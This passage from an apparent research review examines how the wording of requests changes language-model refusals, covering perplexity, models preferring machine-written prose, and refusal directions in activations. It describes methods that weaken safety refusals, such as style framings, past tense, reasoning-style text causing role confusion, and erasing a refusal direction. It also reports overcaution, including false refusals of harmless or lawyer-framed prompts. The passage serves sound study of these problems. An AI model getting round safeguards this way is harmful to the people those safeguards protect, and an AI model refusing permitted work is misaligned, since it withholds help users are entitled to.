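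### Refusals, opinions and facts compared

Buchan's 88-point change comes from matters of taste in one small model, while the Wharton study's 16-point change is an average over seven principles and three newer models. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that opinions are five times as easy to move as refusals.

In both experiments, though, the cues were tested on questions where the model had no firm answer. Llama 3 had no stable preference between tea and coffee, and the Wharton researchers chose substances on which the models' responses varied. The cues had much less effect when the answer was already firm. The friendly prompt rarely got Llama 3 to accept a false fact, and the persuasion prompts had little effect on GPT-4o when it already refused nearly every time. A capable model probably has a firm answer to most multiple-choice questions, which would explain why its accuracy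 hardly changes with tone.

A sense of shared identity made models more likely to comply with borderline requests and to agree with the user's opinions. Politeness did little to improve accuracy, and in Panda and Rai's data, polite requests got past refusals no more often than the original wording.

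## Does writing in the model's own style change the answer?

Users who copy a model's style expect this to help their requests succeed. That style can be wording the model assigns a high probability, the prose of its answers, or the manner of its private reasoning. High-probability wording sometimes improves a model's work, but the effect varies with the task and the model. When models choose between two descriptions, they often favour one written by a model, though preferring a text is different from doing what it asks. A model can also mistake text that sounds like its reasoning for its own reasoning. Most of this research measures accuracy or preference, so it provides little evidence on whether users can avoid a refusal by writing like a chatbot.

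### Wording the model finds likely

A language model can assign a probability to each token of any text, including one that a person wrote. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single number. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose a model gives the three words of "Call me silly" the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick from four equally likely words each time. If the last word were "fatuous" and had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 20.

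Chat models predict ordinary users' messages fairly poorly. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of about 26 for Llama 3 8B Instruct on real users' messages, compared with 5.6 for a model of the same size trained to write like a user. Users therefore have room to write more predictably.

A text can have low perplexity without sounding like a chatbot, however. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the two with the lowest perplexity were one that repeated itself and one with very simple words and sentences. A user could lower the perplexity of a request by repeating it, without making it resemble ChatGPT's writing.

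The idea that likely wording works better comes from Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They reasoned that a model should do better with language that is common in its training data, and used perplexity as a proxy for how common it was. For each of nine tasks, they tested roughly 90 to 180 paraphrases of the instructions on OPT and Bloom, two families of models without chat training.

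The prompt's wording greatly affected accuracy on some tasks. When the largest OPT model sorted news articles by topic, it was right 40.9% of the time with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all prompts for this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so more predictable prompts tended to work better.

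The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Gonen and colleagues also compared perplexity with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On the largest OPT and Bloom models, 12 of 16 correlations for classification and antonyms had the expected negative sign. For film reviews on OPT, the correlation was +0.35, so less predictable prompts did better. Choosing the prompts with the lowest perplexity raised average accuracy by 1.8 points on OPT and 2.3 on Bloom.

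A year later, in *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) found no general pattern linking how predictable a prompt was to how well a model did. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one feature at a time, such as the tense or a single word, and tested five models on six sets of questions. On one set, about whether a text commits its author to a claim, less predictable prompts tended to do better with LLaMA 30B (a rank correlation of +0.46) and worse with OPT 30B (−0.59).

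Familiar words didn't reliably help either. One of the models had learned to classify film reviews from instructions that mostly contained the word "review". It was right 88.8% of the time when the prompt called the text a "review", but 93.1% when the prompt called it a "commentary".

Both studies tested OPT 30B on the same collection of film reviews, and each got a result that contradicts its own conclusion. Less predictable prompts had slightly higher accuracy in the 2022 study (+0.22) and lower accuracy in the 2023 study (−0.37). The difference may come from the prompts. Gonen and colleagues produced many of theirs by translating sentences into another language and back, which can make a sentence both unusual and unclear. Some of the benefit they attributed to familiar wording could therefore have come from clear wording.

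Neither study included typical chatbot conversations. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, came closer by writing ten paraphrases of each request in a range of ordinary user requests. They scored each reply by the estimated chance that a judge would prefer it to a GPT-4 model's reply. The largest Llama 2 chat model averaged 29% over all wordings, 9% for the worst wording of each request, and 55% for the best.

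Perplexity didn't predict which wording would score well. For about 45% of the requests, its correlation with the score was weak or absent, and the remaining correlations were split almost evenly between positive and negative. Each correlation was calculated from only eleven prompts, so more than a third would pass the threshold for "moderate" by chance alone. The models couldn't reliably identify the better wording either. When the researchers showed them the best and worst prompts for a request and asked which would lead to a better reply, the models picked the right one between 50% and 59% of the time.

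Perplexity may still help in choosing instructions for a fixed task. *FamiCom* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the 2022 method to a newer model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The method raised average accuracy on five classification tasks by 3.3 points, although most of the gain came from news articles and accuracy fell on one task. Familiar wording seems to matter less than how easy the question is. Across 28 tasks, a measure of the text's familiarity had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy, while an estimate of how many steps the question required had a correlation of 0.70. Combining the two measures raised the correlation to 0.85.

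### Choosing between human and model prose

A chatbot's style usually means the prose of its answers, which tends to be orderly, complete and free of errors. Several experiments show that models tend to favor this kind of prose. In *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models made each choice twice, with the order reversed the second time, because some models tended to pick whichever description came first.

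These are the shares of choices that went to descriptions by GPT-4:

| Item | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The 53-point gap for products is hard to explain by GPT-4 writing better descriptions, because people should then have preferred them as often as the models did. The gap for films is much smaller, and it disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions. The human participants were only 13 research assistants, who could also say they had no preference. The models are also old now, so the direction of the gaps is more informative than their exact size.

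Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked for the same tendency in hiring, where it could keep someone from getting a job. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then compared it with the person's summary and chose the stronger one. Because both summaries described the same candidate, the candidate's qualifications couldn't explain the choice.

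They report a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of the model's own summary, after adjusting for the quality of the writing. This is a difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(chosen | own summary) − P(chosen | other summary)

When the model must choose between two summaries, a bias of 82% means that it picks its own 91% of the time and the other 9% of the time, a difference of 82 percentage points. The adjustment for quality used measurable features of the text and the judgements of 18 people, so it may have missed some differences in quality.

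At least some models that prefer their own summaries seem to prefer model-written prose in general, rather than their own particular style. When the other summary also came from a model, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had no consistent preference for their own. DeepSeek-V3 did, with a bias of 69% against Llama's summaries and 28% against GPT-4o's. Telling a model to ignore where a summary came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, cut the bias toward its own summaries by 17% to 63%.

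Style accounts for part of a model's preference for its own replies. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how often a model preferred its own replies with how often three other models preferred them. They used the other models' rate as an estimate of the replies' real quality and counted any excess over it as bias. They then had another model rewrite the model's replies and the competing ones in the same style. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. If the rewriting didn't change the content, as their checks suggest, style caused more than half of the bias.

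Chen and colleagues also found that larger models were less biased. In the Qwen2.5 family, the bias was 41.7 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues found particularly strong bias in large models, but they compared model prose with human prose. Both results could be right if a large model rates other models' replies fairly but rates a person's plainer writing too low.

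### Preferring a text and obeying it

In all three experiments, the model had to pick one of two harmless texts. A model that recommends a lamp because its description is well written hasn't done anything it was trained to refuse. It could rate a request as well written and still decline it. Meguimtsop and Acuna found that models usually recognised covert research misconduct but often didn't refuse it, so a model can also go along with a request it judges to be wrong.

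The preference may not even extend to other decisions about text. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. They gave models tasks with requirements that a program could check, such as answering entirely in capital letters. When a draft broke a requirement, they found an edit that fixed it. They then asked the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, and a different model, in a new conversation, whether to accept the edit.

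Across 85 drafts, the models rejected 15.3% of valid corrections to their own work and 20.4% of corrections to another model's. The gap is −5.1 points (95% range −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that models defend their own drafts. When they rejected a correction to their own draft, they nearly always cited a flaw in the edit, and they cited a preference for the original in only one of 39 cases.

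Guey and Bougault point out a weakness in the comparison. The second model always came from a different company's family, and families varied widely in how many edits they rejected, from 9% to 44%. The gap therefore depends partly on which models were compared. The requirements were also simple, and a model might favor its own style more in an essay than in a list of keywords.

### Requests that sound like a model wrote them

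Cao and colleagues tested something close to copying a chatbot's style when they had Llama 2 chat models rewrite users' requests in whatever way the models preferred. Average scores for the replies roughly halved, falling by 10 points for the smallest of three models and by about 13 for the other two. The models may have changed what the requests asked for, so the drop doesn't prove that their style was at fault, but it does show that a model's preferred version of a request can get worse replies than the original.

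Models can score higher on rephrased questions even when the new wording isn't their own. In *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a test of how well models understand sound recordings, the scores of two small models rose from 37.5% to 41.3% and from 43.4% to 48.6% after Qwen3 and then GPT-4o rephrased the questions. However, one of the two models belongs to the same family as Qwen3, and the rephrased questions may also have been clearer than the originals.

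Rewriting messages to resemble a model's training data didn't help in one customer service study. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that people write less politely and less grammatically to chatbots than to human agents. They trained a small Mistral model to identify what customers wanted, using 13,000 messages to human agents, and tested it on messages to chatbots. When another model first rewrote the test messages in the style of the training messages, accuracy fell by 1.9% in relative terms. Zhang and Yu suspect the rewriting removed subtle clues to what the customer meant. Accuracy rose by 2.9% when they instead trained the model on messages in several styles.

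The largest difference comes from simulated users. Researchers often test a chatbot by having a second model play the user, and the second model tends to write like an assistant. Naous and colleagues built an alternative, UserLM-8b, by training a model on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations. On average, a detector of machine-written text rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's messages and 3% for those of GPT-4o playing a user.

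The researchers then had both simulators ask GPT-4o for help with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. At first sight, this suggests that users could gain about 17 points by writing like an assistant.

But the two simulators differed in much more than style:

| Behaviour of the simulated user | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
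|---|---|---|
| Repeated required information | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| Left out optional information | 14.6% | 37.7% |
| Added demands of its own | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Average number of turns, shortest to longest | 4.0 to 5.4 | 2.1 to 6.7 |

UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the information the task required, about 76% compared with 85% for the GPT-4o simulator. Its extra demands, such as function names and bans on certain programming commands, can make a task harder. A person who stated the whole problem clearly in casual language might do just as well as the GPT-4o simulator. To measure the effect of style, a study would need to keep the information, demands and message order the same. None of the tasks involved refusals.

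### Text that sounds like the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning has its own role label. It also has a recognisable style, with many short remarks about what the user wants and what to do next. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on the label or the style.

It is hard to separate the two in ordinary conversations, because text with the reasoning label nearly always sounds like reasoning. Ye and colleagues got around this in four steps:

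1. They collected passages of ordinary web text, which sounded like neither a chatbot nor its user.
2. They put each passage under five different labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.
3. They ran every version through a model and recorded its internal numbers at each token.
4. They trained a linear classifier to work out the label from those numbers.

The researchers' role probe is a linear classifier. For each of the five roles, it computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, then turns the five sums into probabilities. Every passage appeared under all five labels, so the probe could not predict the label from the wording and could learn only how the labels changed those numbers.

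The researchers then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For each token, the probe estimated the probability that it belonged to the model's own reasoning. With the correct labels, this probability averaged 85% for the reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. The probe's training data contained no conversations, so these results were good evidence that it detected a real difference between roles.

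Ye and colleagues next changed the labels and left the words alone. These are the average readings for the text that had originally been reasoning:

| Labels | "Own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Whole conversation labelled as user | 85% |

In the last version, all the text was labeled as a user's, but the probe gave the reasoning text only a 2% chance of being a user's. Text that sounds like reasoning evidently produces much the same internal pattern as the reasoning label does, and in this conversation the style of the text had more effect than its label.

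The result without labels is less striking than it looks, because the five probabilities must add up to 100% and the probe has no option for "none of these". That doesn't explain the result with the user label, where the right option was available. The percentages are average probabilities, so they don't mean that the model mistook 85% of the words for its own.

Other models showed a similar pattern with a different pair of roles. When text that sounded like a user's message carried the tool label, the probe's "user" reading was still between 79% and 88% for three of them. The tool label did raise the "tool" reading to between 9% and 18%, from about 5% or less under the user label. Ye and colleagues conclude that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having it, which is slightly stronger than these numbers support.

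Their further experiments indicate that this role confusion can weaken refusals, and that most of the effect disappears when the characteristic style is removed but the content is kept.

Labels can still greatly affect what a model does. In the experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, Grok 4.1 imitated reckless advice far more often when it came from earlier assistant messages than when it came from a tool. A model may therefore represent the source of a text mainly by its style in one situation and act on the label in another.

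### Refusals and the chatbot's conversational style

The reasoning result comes closest to the popular belief that copying a model's style gets past a refusal, but it concerns a different kind of writing. People who try to copy a chatbot usually copy the even tone, tidy structure and stock phrases of its answers. None of these studies compared refusals of the same request in a user's ordinary prose and in the model's conversational prose, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the belief.

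There is some indirect evidence against a large effect. In Panda and Rai's study, GPT-4.1 wrote the styled prompts, and most of the styles got less compliance than the original wording, so having a model write the request was not enough to raise compliance. But the researchers didn't ask GPT-4.1 to write in its usual style, and most of the models they tested came from other companies, so the prompts weren't in those models' own style.

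A direct test could use the request to be insulted. The plain version would be "Call me a jerk", and the model being tested would rewrite it in its usual style. "The user would appreciate a brief, light-hearted message addressing them as a jerk" would be an unfair rewrite because it adds that the user would enjoy the insult. The test would also need a version by a different model and one by a person, both with the same content as the tested model's version and about the same length and formality.

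If the model's own version did better than the other model's, the model's particular style would be the likely reason. If both did equally well and beat the person's version, the advantage would come from chatbot prose in general. If all three did equally well and beat the plain request, the cause would more likely be length or formality than chatbot style.

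## Why does the wording of a request affect refusal at all?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model might refuse one wording of a request and answer another. Refusal training may cover some ways of asking better than others, or it may teach the model to react to particular words. Wording also carries information about who is asking and why, so a model that ignored it would interpret requests less well. These explanations can all be true at once, and studies of models' internal activations help show how these different causes could produce the same refusal.

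### Gaps in refusal training

Developers can't write a refusal example for every way of asking. If the harmful requests in a training set are mostly plain questions in the present tense, a model may learn to refuse requests that look like those, rather than harmful requests in general. The past-tense study supports this explanation, because adding past-tense refusals to the training data made the model refuse harmful requests in the past tense about as often as those in the present tense.

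In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for a particular style of answer exposes similar gaps. Many prompts in safety tests contain a phrase such as "create a list of". The researchers cut 2,134 harmful prompts down to their subjects and compared the two versions of each on 36 models. Thirty-two of the models complied more often when the style phrase was present.

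One weakness of the comparison is that the missing instruction could explain some of the difference. If "Create a list of healthy snacks" is shortened to "healthy snacks", for example, a model may be unable to infer the task.

A training experiment by the same researchers gives stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of a set of 1,000 harmless instructions. In some versions every instruction asked for a list, and in others every instruction asked for a poem. Every version made the model comply more often with harmful requests, but the increase was largest when those requests matched the style of the training data. For example, training on poems made the model especially likely to comply with harmful requests for poems. It made little difference whether the style phrase came at the start or end of the instruction, but mixing in instructions without a style phrase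 reduced the effect.

Xiao and colleagues call the cause superficial style alignment. The model learns to associate a style with requests it should answer, and applies that association to harmful requests too. Even an ordinary framing can therefore weaken refusal. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, the style phrases associated with extra compliance were more common in that data than the other style phrases.

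Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds safety examples in the style that lacks them. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless instructions in a single style, with or without a small number of safety examples. SafeStyle used 50 examples, rewritten to match that style. The table shows how much compliance with harmful requests in the same style changed, in percentage points:

| Style | No safety examples | Examples in their original styles | Examples in the matching style |
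|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Computer code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching safety examples worked barely better than ordinary ones for lists, but they made the most difference for poems and legal documents. They reduced quality only slightly. On harmless requests for poems, fine-tuning raised the model's score against GPT-4o by 16.6 points with the matching examples and 16.8 points with no safety examples.

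The same kind of gap can produce false refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examined the wording left in harmful training examples after the openly harmful words were removed. This wording is harmless, but a model sees it alongside refusals during training. In the models' internal activations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this wording than the harmless requests they answered were.

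Coverage explains the tense and style results well, but not why some framings make refusal more likely. Most of the emotional tones in Panda and Rai's study lowered compliance, and there is no obvious reason for refusal training to contain more flattery or threats than plain questions.

### Stock refusals and alarming words

Refusal depends on the replies in the training data as well as on gaps in the requests. A typical refusal in a training set opens with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* tests which part causes false refusals. The researchers took models with no chat training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety replies.

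They then asked harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" After training on stock sentences followed by reasons, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to inflate a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it gave instructions. The table shows the results for one set of harmless look-alikes and two sets of harmful requests:

| Safety replies in training | Look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
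|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% and 4% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Removing the stock sentence raised the share of look-alikes answered by 32 points but made the model slightly less safe. Replacing it with a polite phrase that refuses nothing raised the share by only 5 points, so most of the harm seems to come from starting every safety reply the same way, whatever the opening means. The model can learn to produce a fixed opening in response to a single word in the request, regardless of the rest.

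The researchers checked this by estimating which words in a request most affected the start of the reply. For 79 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, they judged by hand whether those words reflected the meaning of the question. The words did so in 78 cases after the model was trained on reasons alone, but in only 7 after it was trained on stock sentences with reasons. In 48 of the other 72 cases, the most influential words merely looked risky.

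In another experiment, the researchers used the stock sentence only when a training request contained one chosen word, and otherwise gave only reasons. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. For "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%, and for "drug" from 80% to 70%. The largest drop was for "money", from 60% to 36%, but this evidence is weaker because that rate also fell to 42% when the stock sentence was tied to any of the other words. Each rate comes from 50 questions, so a 6-point drop is only three answers.

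Stock refusals may also be becoming less common. Li and colleagues collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons. If the newer models' training data changed in the same way, this explanation should fit older models better.

A single word can still affect whether some recent models refuse a request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they added one unrelated alarming word to the end of prompts that the models had answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, replacing one word with a milder synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that had little influence changed refusals by at most 2 points.

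One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, could usually pick out the added word as the one that didn't belong when the researchers asked in a new chat, but it still refused more often when the word was in the prompt. However, when the researchers added especially alarming words to harmless prompts, the model treated the word as part of the request in nearly all its refusals. The word may have changed what the model understood the user to be asking for, so these refusals weren't necessarily reactions to the word alone.

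Zhang and colleagues also tried adding words that they expected to lower refusals. They chose 24 words from six groups, including fictional, educational and professional ones, but no group clearly did so. The largest drop, for the fictional words, was 2.9 points, with a margin of error that included no change. Words describing a style of writing, which the researchers found by scanning the whole vocabulary, lowered refusals by 30 points on harmless prompts and by less on harmful ones.

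These results may explain why a request can fail in one paraphrase and succeed in another. They may also explain why calling a request hypothetical does so little on average, since the alarming words are still there. The past-tense result is harder to explain this way, because a question about the past can keep every alarming word. Zhang and colleagues also don't show where the sensitivity comes from, because they didn't compare models before and after safety training.

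### Directions inside the model

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a particular way of moving through that space.

Two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Suppose a model represents each request by two numbers, and that harmful requests average (5, 6) while harmless ones average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The position of any request (a, b) along this direction is

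score = 0.6a + 0.8b

which is 7.8 for the average harmful request and 2.8 for the average harmless one. Say the model refuses when the score is above 6. If "Call me a jerk" lies at (5, 5), its score is 7 and the model refuses. A coaching version at (6, 2) has a score of 5.2, so the model answers. A third version at (9, 2) is further from the original than the coaching version is, but its score is still 7. A change of wording can therefore alter the activations a great deal without affecting refusal, provided that it moves them in some other direction.

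Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated such differences for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They concluded that each model has one direction that controls refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

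Zhang and colleagues calculated a direction in the model's activations from pairs of alarming and neutral words. They found that the further a new word moved the activations along this direction, the more refusals tended to rise. When they moved the activations along it directly, without changing the text, refusals rose by 4 to 39 points.

Later work complicates the claim that there is only one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned safety, and others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The researchers measured the similarity of the directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6,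 or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees.

Yet pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same result, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One produced moral objections, and another produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain this with a core of internal features that all the kinds of refusal share, plus more specialised features. At the strengths they report in most detail, the models refused almost everything, which left little room for refusal rates to differ between directions, but they describe the same pattern at lower strengths. Both papers could be right if many different signals feed into one decision to refuse.

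Recognising harm may be one of those signals rather than the decision itself. According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can comply with a request while still representing it internally as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that refusal follows the harmfulness signal in two of four models, though the evidence for one of them is only correlational. In the third, refusal follows moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth is unclear. A separation between harmfulness and refusal would explain why models in the research misconduct study often did work that they recognised as misconduct when asked.

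The task can also affect where a request lies. Maskey and colleagues put sensitive-sounding texts into twelve task frames, such as translation and summarising by keywords. Six of the frames had 186 harmless texts each, which makes their rates easier to compare. On these, Llama 3.1 8B had the following false refusal rates:

| Task | False refusals |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the words | 0.5% |
| Shuffle the letters | 1.6% |
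| Label the parts of speech | 1.6% |
| Continue the text | 5.9% |
| Draft a message based on it | 6.5% |
| Reply to it in conversation | 9.1% |

The model refused more often when the task called for new writing. Some of that caution is reasonable, because new writing can repeat or extend harmful material in a way that shuffled letters can't.

Maskey and colleagues then calculated a separate refusal direction for each task. For harmful requests, the directions were similar, and the best single direction accounted for 79.7% of the set. For false refusals in Llama, it accounted for only 46.9%. Changing the task might therefore do more to avoid a mistaken refusal than a correct one, but the evidence comes mainly from Llama. The two figures were closer in a small Qwen model (78.9% and 74.6%) and a small Gemma model (73.5% and 67.3%).

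Directions in a model's activations describe what happens when it refuses, but they don't explain why a given wording shifts those activations. The same shift could come from a gap in training, an alarming word, or a sensible judgement about what the user wants. It might also come from role confusion, if the text sounds like the model's own reasoning.

### Wording as evidence of purpose

People choose their words for reasons, so wording tells a reader something about the writer. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask how to open a locked shed want to steal from it. If 20% of the thieves but only 0.5% of the others add "without the owner noticing", the chance that a person who writes this is a thief is

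(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 29%.

Refusing this version and answering the plain one would be reasonable, although both ask for the same information.

Reassuring words are weaker evidence, because anyone can write them. If 60% of honest people and 50% of thieves say the shed is theirs, the chance that someone who says so is a thief falls only from 1% to about 0.8%. If thieves were more likely than honest people to offer a reassurance, offering one would count against the user. A careful reader should therefore react more strongly to signs of a bad purpose than to claims of a good one. This would fit the experiment on 35 models, where calling a request real lowered compliance and the academic and deceptive framings did not change average compliance.

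OpenAI's older method of refusal training explicitly relied on the user's purpose. Yuan and colleagues write that it "centers on the intent implied in the prompt". When o3 answered one version of a technical request and refused the other, it described the first in its written reasoning as a calculation and the second as dangerous instructions. The newer method mainly evaluates the reply, but purpose still matters. If a user states a clear intent to do harm, the policy calls for refusing even general information that the model could otherwise give.

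The apparent purpose of a request predicts several of the larger framing effects. A debate coach and a political campaigner want a fallacious argument for different purposes, and Claude and GPT each refused the two at correspondingly different rates. Past-tense questions may also be refused less often because people who ask about history are often just curious. But a single message often contains too little information to judge its purpose. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), mental health professionals contrasted chatbots with clinicians, who explore the need behind a request. Both professionals and users wanted models to ask clarifying questions before refusing.

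Stating a legitimate purpose can make a model refuse more often. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects that come up in criminal law. Some versions began with a statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. These introductions increased refusals in three of the models, by a factor of 2 to 20 depending on the model and topic. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without an introduction, and its refusal rate barely changed with one.

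*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes the same problem for people who defend computer systems. Models refused their requests more often when they said they had authorisation. The paper suggests that an explicit justification may signal that the subject is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims people use in jailbreaks. In the second case, the model would be treating the claim as evidence of the user's purpose, but giving too much weight to dishonest users.

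The legal study also tested translations, which are hard to reconcile with a judgement about purpose. These are the refusals out of 1,000 harmless prompts, with and without the supreme court introduction:

| Model | French, without | French, with | German, without | German, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 14 | 250 | 19 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 165 | 461 | 160 | 521 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62 | 125 | 40 | 74 |
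| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The introduction makes the same claim about the user in French and German, but in Apertus it added 236 refusals in French and 12 in German. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss indirect ones, but they also read German replies from Apertus and confirmed that it was answering. Uneven training across languages is a more likely explanation for this gap than a difference in what the model inferred about the user.

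## When should framing change the answer, and how do developers handle it?

Novelists, teachers and researchers often have honest reasons to ask about imagined situations, so a model should not treat a burglary in a novel like a plan for a real one. It also should not accept every such framing, because anyone can type "this is for a novel". Developers could make models less sensitive to wording by training on safety examples in more styles, or by rewriting every request in neutral language. But rewriting could remove the novelist's explanation, which the model needs.

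### Frames that change what an answer is good for

One test is whether the framing changes what someone could do with the answer, or only how the request looks. Suppose a magicians' club runs a chatbot and instructs it not to reveal how tricks work. A novelist asks it for a scene in which a magician makes a coin vanish. The scene only has to describe what the audience sees, so nobody could learn the trick from it. If the novelist wants the magician to teach an apprentice every step, a reader could perform the trick from the dialogue, so the scene would give away as much as a plain explanation.

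In other cases the framing is cosmetic, and the model should treat the request like the plain version and not distrust the user because of the framing. Someone who asks "Hypothetically, if I sold my bicycle for more than I paid, would I owe tax?" can apply the answer to a real sale. The plain question is harmless, so the model should answer both versions.

A more sensitive case is a request from a novelist whose character makes a dangerous substance at home. The scene may need the character's fear, the suspicious neighbours and the consequences, none of which would help a reader make the substance. Working instructions, however, would still work outside the story. A model can write the scene without them at little loss to the novel.

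The test is hardest on people whose work requires realistic examples of harmful material. A trainer who wants a realistic scam email to show to staff is asking for something a scammer could send unchanged, so "for training" counts as cosmetic even though the trainer is honest. A label such as "example of a scam" doesn't help much, because anyone can delete it. The decision depends on how much harm the email could do and on whether there is better evidence of its purpose than the user's word. For example, a company that sells such training could describe its business in its own instructions to the model, which an ordinary user can't write.

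### Written policies on fiction and intent

OpenAI's October 2025 specification allowed context to change the answer for some kinds of content. Models were not to produce erotica or extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where it was appropriate. For violent extremism, both the request and the reply had to show an educational purpose. A model could quote a short piece of propaganda if it labeled it as such and explained the harm, but quoting it without comment was a violation. The model could not write a recruitment pamphlet, even with a disclaimer, and was supposed to explain in general terms how such pamphlets work instead.

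Stated intent can also justify a different answer when the information and its possible uses are the same. OpenAI illustrated this with a geometry question about the volume of a spherical weapon. The model should do the calculation if the user merely asks, but refuse if the user says they plan to build the weapon. It also shouldn't refuse and then supply the formula "if you're just asking" about spheres. Refusing keeps nothing from the user, since the formula is in any school textbook, but OpenAI reasoned that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

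When the user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules out an answer, the model should assume good intentions and comply. OpenAI told models never to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intent. One argument for this rule is that a dishonest user would give the acceptable answer. The rule seems to conflict with *Beyond the Single Turn*, in which mental health professionals wanted models to ask questions before refusing. The two positions are compatible if the model asks what kind of help the person needs and doesn't base its decision about refusing on the reply.

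After smaller changes in August 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A model might therefore give more weight to a user's claim to be writing a novel if the user has spent weeks discussing its chapters.

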